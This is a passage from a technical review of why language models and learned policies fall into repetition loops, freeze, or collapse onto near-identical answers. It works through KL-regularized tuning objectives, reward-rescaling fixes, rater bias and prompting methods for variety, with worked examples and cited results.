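In both Qwen families, loops of repeated statements became rarer as the models grew, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Digit loops did not become rarer with size, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Digit loops also persisted at temperature 1. The two closed models at the bottom looped least, but they ran at their providers' default settings, so the difference may not come from better training.

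Duan and colleagues also found that a model's reasoning starts to repeat before its wording does. The model first restates much the same content in different words, often in sentences that open with "But" or "Wait", and later repeats itself exactly. A penalty on repeated wording therefore takes effect only after the model has stopped making progress.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had some reinforcement learning that Phi-4-reasoning lacked, and it looped just as often. *Athanor* (2026), which describes AI agents that run training experiments, suggests why. One of its agents trained a model with GRPO on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Those answers rarely looped, so the training seldom penalized loops, and the model kept looping under greedy decoding. To fix this, the agent generated a quarter of the training answers greedily, so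 that looping answers would appear in training and score worse.

Rewarding individual steps may also help. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the loop rate on AIME 2025 was 26.5% with this approach and 48.1% with a method that rewards whole answers. But the paper's definition of a loop was much broader and included any response with more than 20 phrases of self-correction, some of which may have been useful checking.

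### Policies that stop and do not restart

For a policy that acts in the world, the equivalent of repeating a sentence is often doing nothing. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case, which it calls the inertia problem. Some driving policies trained in a simulator to imitate an expert stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

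Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the policy chooses an action ten times a second. "Stay" is right 299 times and "go" once. A policy that has learned only that stopped cars stay stopped is right 99.7% of the time, so learning to use the light would lower the training loss only slightly. If the policy always takes the most likely action, the car never moves again. Sampling would eventually restart the car, but at a random moment, possibly before the light changes.

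This is a learning error, because a policy that read the light correctly would go on green. Codevilla and colleagues tried to correct it by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights. Adding more data did not reliably help. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, and performance in unfamiliar settings sometimes fell as the dataset grew.

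A recent experiment with a real robot arm suggests that the cause is in the data instead. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket. The human demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. One of the four, Diffusion Policy, never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses and retrained it, the policy failed to start in only 15 of 150.

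These policies receive camera images and joint positions, but not the elapsed time. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so staying put is nearly always the correct prediction, even for a policy that fits the data perfectly. More demonstrations of the same kind would not change that. SmolVLA, another of the four, failed to start in 22 of 40 attempts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 19 of 40 after training on 200.

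The pauses cannot be the whole cause, because the other two policies were trained on the same demonstrations and never froze. One of them, ACT, predicts 3.3 seconds of movement at a time, which is long enough to include the end of a typical pause. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, which did freeze, predict about 1.6 seconds. But π0.5, the other policy that never froze, also predicts about 1.6 seconds, and Cowling has no explanation for why it always started moving.

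Developers also can't simply delete every pause from the training data. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that experts often slow down or pause where a task needs precision, and that policies trained on their demonstrations tend to get stuck in the same places.

A stuck policy may already have the skill it needs. The robot policies in *CoachSI* (2026) completed 79% and 86% of single-step tasks, but once they stalled in a longer task, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the overall instruction with one for the next step made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task, a gain of 10.5 percentage points, but most stalled runs still did not recover.

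Software agents also repeat themselves, and how often they do so depends heavily on how they plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash on questions that required calling search and database tools. When the model planned one step at a time, it repeated an identical call in 30% to 45% of tasks, often after the first call had failed. When it planned the whole sequence in advance, the rate was 1.9% on one set of tasks and 5.9% on another. Both conditions used the same model, so the drop came from the change in planning rather than from better training.

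### Models that talk to one another

These results give some hope that better learning, better data and some randomness will together get rid of loops, but long conversations between models are a harder case. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given no particular task. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity and mutual gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

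Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and did not intentionally train for it. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. But when the two copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. The drift therefore depended partly on a setup that kept them talking past the conversation's natural end.

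One proposed explanation is that each copy reflects the other's tone slightly more strongly, so a small bias grows with every turn. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. The conversations began similarly but ended in a style characteristic of each model, whatever the topic, and repeat runs ended similarly.

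In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of narrowing. In their basic setup, three copies of a model talked for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic. The vocabulary kept growing, but the content soon stopped moving away from where it began. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meaning.

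They then tried 13 interventions, including different prompts, mixtures of models, more participants, removing the memory of earlier rounds and training for variety, but none reliably restored variety of meaning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its measured variety of meaning within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for variety made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one degenerated into different nonsense.

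A single model that kept reading its own output also leveled off, so the effect does not require several participants. Kong and colleagues tested ten models, including three frontier models, and found no sign that more capable models narrowed less.

This is evidence against assuming that capability alone will solve the problem, but it concerns something broader than loops, since a conversation can stay on the same few ideas without repeating a sentence. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the tests could have missed modest improvements. The models also received almost no new information, whereas people on Reddit bring in news and experience from outside the thread.

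It is also unclear what better learning would mean here. Few training texts are conversations in which copies of one speaker talk for 1,000 rounds with nothing to do, so a model could predict human writing very well and still behave oddly in that situation.

### What would settle it

Distillation allows the most direct test, because researchers can compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's. They could train students of several sizes, for different lengths of time, on the same teacher's responses, then measure how far each student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, especially just before a loop starts. If the rate of loops under greedy decoding falls to the teacher's rate as that distance shrinks, better learning is enough to remove the student's extra loops, but the teacher's own loops would need another explanation.

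The same experiment should vary the data. One group of students could train on ordinary responses and another on responses that seldom return to an approach that has already failed. If the second group loops less even though both groups match their teachers equally well, the improvement comes from what the teacher demonstrates. For robots, adding a clock or a memory to a policy trained on uncut demonstrations would test whether it freezes because it has no record of how long it has been waiting.

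Conversations between models require a different comparison because there is no teacher to match. Researchers could have models of increasing size, trained on the same data, hold long conversations with and without a steady supply of new documents. If the documents keep the conversations varied at every size, then conversations narrow mainly because they lack new information. If larger models' conversations still narrow as much as smaller models' do, even with the documents, better text prediction is unlikely to prevent it.

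## Does the tuning objective itself call for near-identical answers?

Chat models often answer an open request in nearly the same way every time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a preference-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and the model often gave the doctor the same name. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on a few answers although many others would be as good.

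One explanation is that near-identical answers are the best solution to the tuning objective, so a developer who optimized it perfectly would still get them. Other researchers start from the same formula but think its ideal solution keeps more variety and that training doesn't reach it.

### The objective and its solution

Let R(y) be the reward for an answer y, ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and π(y) its probability under the tuned model. Tuning usually tries to maximize

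J = E[R(y)] − β × KL(π‖ref)

where E is the average over the tuned model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence gives

J = Σ π(y) [R(y) − β log π(y) + β log ref(y)]

J = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The values ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) need not sum to 1, but dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution:

G(y) = ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

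The objective then becomes

J = β log Z − β × KL(π‖G)

The first term does not depend on the tuned model, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals G, so G is the only optimal solution. Talwar and colleagues relied on the same result when they trained models toward the power distribution.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the KL penalty, if one text has the highest reward, the best model always produces that text. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

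For any two answers, Z cancels out of the odds:

G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] × exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β)

Suppose someone asks for a gift idea. The reference model suggests a book 90% of the time, a plant 9% and a kite 1%. The reward is 0.8 for either the book or the plant, and 0.9 for the kite.

| | Book | Plant | Kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Best solution, β = 1 | 89.9% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
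| Best solution, β = 0.1 | 88.5% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Best solution, β = 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 99.6% |

The kite's advantage of 0.1 multiplies its odds against the book by about 2.7 at β = 0.1, 22,000 at β = 0.01, and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.001.

The book is ten times as likely as the plant in every row. They have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

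Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Multiplying all rewards and β by ten leaves the solution unchanged, so the value of β means little except in comparison with the size of the reward gaps.

### Collapse as the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that under common settings, collapse is the correct solution to the tuning objective, so more data or better optimization would not remove it. The paper counts a solution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. With a weak KL penalty, the solution fails this test when rewards differ slightly, as with the kite. When rewards are equal, it fails at any β if the reference model makes one good answer much more likely than another, as it makes the book more likely than the plant.

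Differences in reward and differences in probability under the reference model can offset each other, but only near one value of β. The kite and the book are equally likely at β = 0.022. In a simulation with 100 possible tokens, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the solution would switch from a likely token with a reward of 0.75 to a less likely one with a reward of 1 at β = 0.132. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

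Reversing the KL penalty might seem to help, since the forward direction favored the even spread in the earlier example of formal and casual letters. But that example concerned a model too crude to match its target. Here the penalty also changes the target. With KL(ref‖π) as the penalty, the best solution is

G(y) = β ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the gift example at β = 0.01, the kite gets 90% instead of 99.6%, and the book is still ten times as likely as the plant. The forward penalty is gentler here, but the solution still concentrates on one gift.

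GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

This collapse goes further than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the best solution keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2, so 2 should disappear only if the base model almost never wrote it. Any run that settled on 2 reversed the base model's preference, which the best solution never does. The experiment shows that tuning can destroy variety, but the objective's best solution probably isn't the whole cause.

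### Rescaling the rewards

The formula for the odds also shows which rewards would make all good answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues use it to change the rewards in each batch of sampled answers:

1. Choose a threshold, and count every answer with at least that reward as good.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one that the reference model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
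3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β [log ref(z) − log ref(y)].
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

With a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.01, the book is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.8. The plant's reward rises to 0.823, which exactly makes up for its lower reference probability. The kite's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.845. The new best solution gives each gift a probability of one third.

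The method ignores differences above the threshold, so a low threshold promotes mediocre answers as much as excellent ones. It also equalizes the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. If there were a thousand good ways to suggest a kite and ten to suggest a book, the ideal solution would suggest a kite 99% of the time.

In the number task, many runs with rescaled rewards produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested open-ended requests by training Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model. They compared the rescaled versions with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar reinforcement learning method.

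| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| Rescaled, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| Rescaled, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The rescaled versions scored higher on quality, but the evidence on variety is mixed. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct kinds of answer, so there was little loss to reverse. Each count has a standard error of about 0.25, and only the forward version clearly increased the count. Training did reduce variety of meaning, and rescaling did not restore it.

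The third test was drug discovery. A chemical language model writes molecules as text, and its reward combines a molecule's predicted binding strength to a target with how easy the molecule is to make. Adding the rescaling to REINVENT, an established method, took only a few lines of code and modestly raised the number of different high-reward molecules, by 4% to 12% across two tasks and two reward thresholds. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

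### Why some probability for every answer is not enough

Researchers have also drawn the opposite conclusion from the same formula. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly flawed steps in math solutions and another to detect them. They prove that under a KL penalty the best solution gives some probability to every output that the reference model allows, and conclude that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

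The proof is right, but a distribution can give every answer some probability and still produce the same one almost every time. At β = 0.001, the best solution in the gift example gives the book a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴², so in practice the model will never suggest it. Entropy describes the loss of variety better. It falls from 0.52 bits in the reference model to 0.04 bits at β = 0.01.

The standard Juneja and colleagues use would mean that no language model could collapse, because a language model gives every possible next token a positive probability before any truncation. Juneja and colleagues also note that the objective's solution concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens, which is the point GX-Chen and colleagues make.

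A KL penalty can still leave more variety than no penalty. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which tunes image generators, uses β = 0.01 and 0.02 and credits the penalty with reducing mode collapse. Whether such values are strong enough to preserve variety depends on the reward gaps between outputs. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output over the lower one by about 150.

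### How a majority takes almost everything

The reward gaps usually come from people who compare pairs of answers. Developers fit the reward model so that the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between the two rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the gap is log [p/(1 − p)], and putting it into the formula gives

G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

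At β = 0.1, tuning therefore raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The table covers the case where the reference model gives both answers the same probability.

| Raters who prefer the answer | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues proved this result for reinforcement learning with a reward model and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They assumed that the reward model exactly matches the share of raters who prefer each answer and that training reaches the best solution. Under those assumptions, a slight preference for one of two synonyms can almost eliminate the other from the model's answers.

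Whether that is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If 40% of people really prefer the less popular answer, a model that never gives it represents them badly. If they picked it by mistake, amplifying the majority preference removes errors, much as a vote does. In the chat data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

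They propose separating two effects of the KL penalty. The penalty equals the average surprisal of the tuned model's answers under the reference model, minus the tuned model's entropy. Giving the entropy its own weight η changes the best solution to

G(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/η) × exp(R(y)/η)

Setting η equal to β gives the usual objective, and setting it to 1 makes the raters' shares count in their original proportions. Any η above β flattens the usual solution rather than sharpening it, by raising each whole answer's probability to a power below 1 and rescaling.

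However, a larger η also flattens the reference model's distribution. At β = 0.1 and η = 1, a text that is ten billion times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only ten times less likely. Since there is far more bad text than good text, quality should suffer at high η. Slocum and colleagues found that quality did fall and that intermediate values worked best, which they attribute partly to noisy comparisons.

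They tested the method by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on the chat comparisons and drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of variety. In all nine combinations, the method balanced quality and variety better than DPO with a higher token temperature. In six of them, it also beat DPO combined with top-k, nucleus or min-p sampling.

In a separate math test, models got up to 128 attempts per problem. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the method scored 10 points higher than ordinary DPO and 4 points higher than DPO at a higher temperature. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where variety matters less. These experiments show that the weight on entropy affects variety, but they do not test whether ordinary tuned models' answers follow the power law in the table.

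### When training misses the best solution

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the best solution is less narrow than the phrase "designed to mode collapse" suggests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. As β approaches zero, the best solution approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 100%. If the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones 25% each, the correct answers' probabilities approach 20%, 44% and 36%.

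The best solution raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a model that reached it would never do worse than the reference model with any number of attempts. Trained models sometimes do worse. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the base model with one attempt per problem but 3.8 points behind with 8,192. If the same reversal occurs on the problems used for training, then training did not reach the best solution.

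Dymetman attributes the collapse to models that cannot represent the best solution exactly. Suppose that in the example with five answers, the model can only choose between two policies. The first keeps nearly the right proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong 2% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to one correct answer. The second policy scores better on the objective at any β below about 0.064. This shows how a weak penalty can cause collapse, but not how closely a large language model can approach the best solution.

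Dymetman proposes training toward the reference model with its wrong answers removed, and measuring the distance in the forward direction, which heavily penalizes missing a correct answer. This differs from adding a forward KL penalty to the reward, which GX-Chen and colleagues found insufficient. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the collapse to reverse KL, and proposes training toward a distribution over sampled answers using an approximation of forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL.

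Sampling can remove correct answers too. Gai and colleagues analyze a simplified setting in which training rewards only the correct answers that appeared in a finite sample and treats all others as wrong. With 16 samples, a correct answer with a probability of 20% appears at least once 97% of the time, but one with a probability of 1% appears only 15% of the time. They call this selection bias. Real training keeps drawing new samples, so a rare answer gets more chances to appear, but its probability may have fallen by then.

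They also describe a reinforcement bias, in which likelier correct answers gain more probability. But the gain is proportional to the starting probability, so the odds between correct answers do not change. For example, if an answer at 10% rises to 20%, one at 1% rises to 2%. Of the two biases, only selection makes the distribution over correct answers narrower than the reference model's.

Their remedy subtracts a multiple of a correct answer's log-probability from its reward, which favors unlikely correct answers. When rewards are equal and the multiple is β, this has the same best solution as GX-Chen and colleagues' rescaling. For wrong answers, they add the log-probability instead, which penalizes unlikely errors most. Across several models and five math benchmarks, the method improved accuracy over GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64 attempts.

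A simple entropy bonus, which rewards variety among right and wrong answers alike, was less reliable. Gai and colleagues measured its effect on four tasks, using the success rate with eight attempts.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Math problems | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
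| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The trend is only suggestive because it comes from four tasks, but it fits the earlier finding that the value of spreading probability depends on how many good outputs exist.

### When common answers get larger updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the maximization of average reward itself. They analyze a learner that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, has one adjustable score for each, and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. For any two outcomes,

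rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Two correct outcomes have the same a. While some errors remain, a is positive, so the more common outcome pulls ahead.

Suppose one correct answer starts at 20%, another at 10%, and a single wrong answer has the other 70%. By the time this learner is 99% accurate, the first correct answer has gone from twice as likely as the second to about 14 times as likely. This ratio keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because *a* approaches zero as the errors disappear.

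Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only opposes this drift, but their equation describes the reward term alone. A learner that also followed the penalty's gradient would eventually settle at the best solution derived earlier, where the odds are back at 2. With a small β, the penalty's effect is weak, so a real training run could end long before that. Some developers now omit the penalty, which leaves nothing in the objective to restore the odds.

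An experiment by Sinha and colleagues separates the drift from the starting odds fairly well. Their grid had two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy that chose evenly among the paths would reach the first destination 83% of the time. After GRPO training with an entropy bonus, nearly 100% of runs went there, although the policy had found both destinations early on.

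To correct this, they divide each reward by the outcome's share of the current group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach one correct outcome and 2 reach another, each of the 12 gets a reward of 1.33 and each of the 2 gets 8, so both outcomes receive the same total reward. In theory, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning tasks for language models in which every valid answer is known.

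| Task | Valid answers found, GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than those from rescaling in the chat test, but HypoSpace suits the method because the same outcome can appear several times in a group. If 16 stories all differ, each counts as equally rare and the correction does nothing. Making probability proportional to reward can also give most of the probability to mediocre answers. If one answer has a reward of 1 and 99 others have 0.1, the best one gets only about 9%.

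The chemistry results are harder to interpret. On one task, REINVENT found about one molecule with a reward above 0.8 in 5,000 evaluations, while the corrected method found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues tested REINVENT on a task with the same name, it found 100 such molecules in only about 1,430 evaluations. Some of the corrected method's gain is therefore probably due to a weak baseline.

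An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attributes mode collapse to the baseline that many algorithms subtract from the reward. In its example, a model gets a reward of 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", and the baseline is the last reward. Each "party" lowers the baseline, so the next "wedding" exceeds it and is reinforced again, without limit. Subtracting a separate baseline for each word stops this, and the probability of "wedding" settles at about 62%.

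In a small prisoner's dilemma experiment, the change prevented collapse, but results varied between runs and the policy may have been drifting toward choosing at random. A commenter objected that mode collapse comes from insufficient exploration, not from a fluctuating baseline. The post's main author later came to think that tuning on human feedback contributed less to collapse in language models than he had believed.

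### What would tell these accounts apart

Researchers could test this directly on a task with a few dozen possible answers, where they could calculate the best solution exactly and compare trained models with it. The most informative pair would be two correct answers with equal rewards but unequal probabilities under the reference model. If the objective's ideal solution explains the result, the odds of the likelier answer over the other should stay at the reference model's value. If the drift described by Sinha and colleagues is responsible, those odds should first grow and then, with a KL penalty and enough training, come back down.

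Varying the number of samples per group would test selection bias, since larger groups should preserve more rare answers. Varying model size would test Dymetman's account. At the same β, a model that can match the best solution more closely should collapse less.

The majority effect needs a separate test with artificial raters who prefer one of two answers 60% of the time, where both answers are equally likely before tuning. After tuning to convergence, the preferred answer should appear about 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. Because the experimenter sets the preferences, human raters' taste for familiar text could not explain the result.

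## Do human raters and training data narrow a model's answers?

Even with a better objective, a tuned model could give near-identical answers if raters prefer familiar text or the example answers in its training data are alike. There is evidence for both causes. In one family of models that researchers traced through each stage of training, the examples seem to matter more, and the size of the raters' effect is uncertain.

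### How alike the answers are

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models with stories people had posted on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction. They chose 44 prompts, each with two human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. Each model also wrote two stories per prompt. Judges read a reference story and two others on the same prompt, and chose which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference.

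People judged 100 of these sets. When one model had written the reference, they picked a different model's story over a person's 91% of the time. When a person had written the reference, they still picked a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 sets.

An automatic judge that agreed with the people 82% of the time extended the comparison to 53,240 sets. For most models, the judge rated a second story by the same model as more similar to the first than a story from another source was in 80% to 90% of cases. For human stories, the figure was only 31%, though the contrast is somewhat unfair because the two human stories had different authors. But stories from different models also resembled one another more than they resembled human stories.

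D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write a kind of average story, so their stories are close to each human story but vary less than human stories do. Similarly, the most likely run of the biased coin from earlier is closer to typical runs than they are to each other. Over 100 flips, a run of all heads differs from a typical run in only about 40 places, while two typical runs differ in about 48.

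Models differ more in how they write than in what they write. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts, then compared them on 25 measures. For each measure they computed

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

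The random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn across all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
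| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Way of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The score for overall meaning is high partly because the answers share a topic. Random pairs mostly answer different questions, so any two answers to the same question look close by comparison. The test also included no human answers, so people might score just as high.

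The measure of overall meaning is also rough. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. When people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, their ratings correlated at 0.42 with the embedding measure and at 0.61 with sentence-by-sentence matching.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. The evidence that individual models are becoming more repetitive is therefore stronger than the evidence that different models are converging on the same answers.

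### When raters prefer familiar text

Tuning amplifies small differences in reward, and raters may consistently favor answers that were already likely. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference typicality bias. The paper cites psychological research that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

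They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the base model, which also serves as the reference model. Leaving out a noise term, the reward is

R(y) = T(y) + α log ref(y)

where T(y) is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. (In power sampling, α was the exponent. Here it is a weight.) As the previous section showed, the best solution to the tuning objective is proportional to ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

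G(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(T(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log ref(y))

G(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(T(y)/β)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. The odds of the first over the second rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11, so when the tuned model gives one of the two, it gives the first about 92% of the time. Among equally good answers, tuning produces the same power distribution that Karan and Du deliberately sample from to improve math answers.

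To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more probable answer was also rated more helpful. Their estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

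These estimates are good evidence of a preference for likely text, but they can't be used directly in the formula, because they were fitted to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03 instead of 6.7, and odds of 1.5 barely change. The effect would be larger for short answers and weak penalties. For a 20-token joke at β = 0.01, the exponent would be about 3.9.

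Part of the measured preference may reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one.

In a second check, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared five base models with four preference datasets and found that the models agreed with the recorded preferences more often than chance. GPT-4 had made the judgments in one of these datasets, so a preference for likely text is not necessarily a product of human psychology.

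### Asking for several answers at once

If a tuned model strongly favors one joke about coffee, asking for a joke five times may produce the same joke five times. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes in one prompt, along with the probability of each. The most likely list of five should contain different jokes, even if one joke is always the most likely single answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities also prompts the model to approximate the range of answers it learned before tuning.

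They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five, keeping the total number of answers the same. The variety score in the table is based on embeddings, and people rated variety from 1 to 4.

| Task and measure | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, variety score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
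| Jokes, variety score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain in the variety score. In the human ratings, it accounts for nearly all of the gain for jokes but little for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones. Asking only for answers below a probability threshold increased variety further.

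A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found no clear benefit from the probabilities. It added up the quality scores of all the distinct answers a model gave and expressed the total as a percentage of the highest possible score. These are the results for 200 answers to open-ended questions.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers you can think of | 26.1% | 24.8% |
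| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Original verbalized sampling instructions, adapted to ask for all answers | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| The same, without probabilities | 24.6% | 16.9% |

Adding probabilities to the simple request lowered its score, and adding them to the longer instructions raised their score by less than a point. The simple request did best with both models. The score also reflects quality, so these results do not directly contradict the earlier gains in variety, but they suggest that simply asking for a list is enough to get many good answers.

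Asking for a list lowers the average quality of the answers, though. When Liu and colleagues chose a model at random for each question and requested 50 answers one at a time, they got about 14 distinct answers, and average quality was 4.9 out of 10. When they asked for all possible answers, they got about 28 distinct ones, and average quality was 3.7. Quality also declined as a list went on.

Even a direct request for a different story may not stop a model from writing like other models. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier model-written stories for a prompt and asked for one as different from them as possible. The new stories still resembled other models' stories much more than they resembled human stories.

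### Where in training the variety disappears

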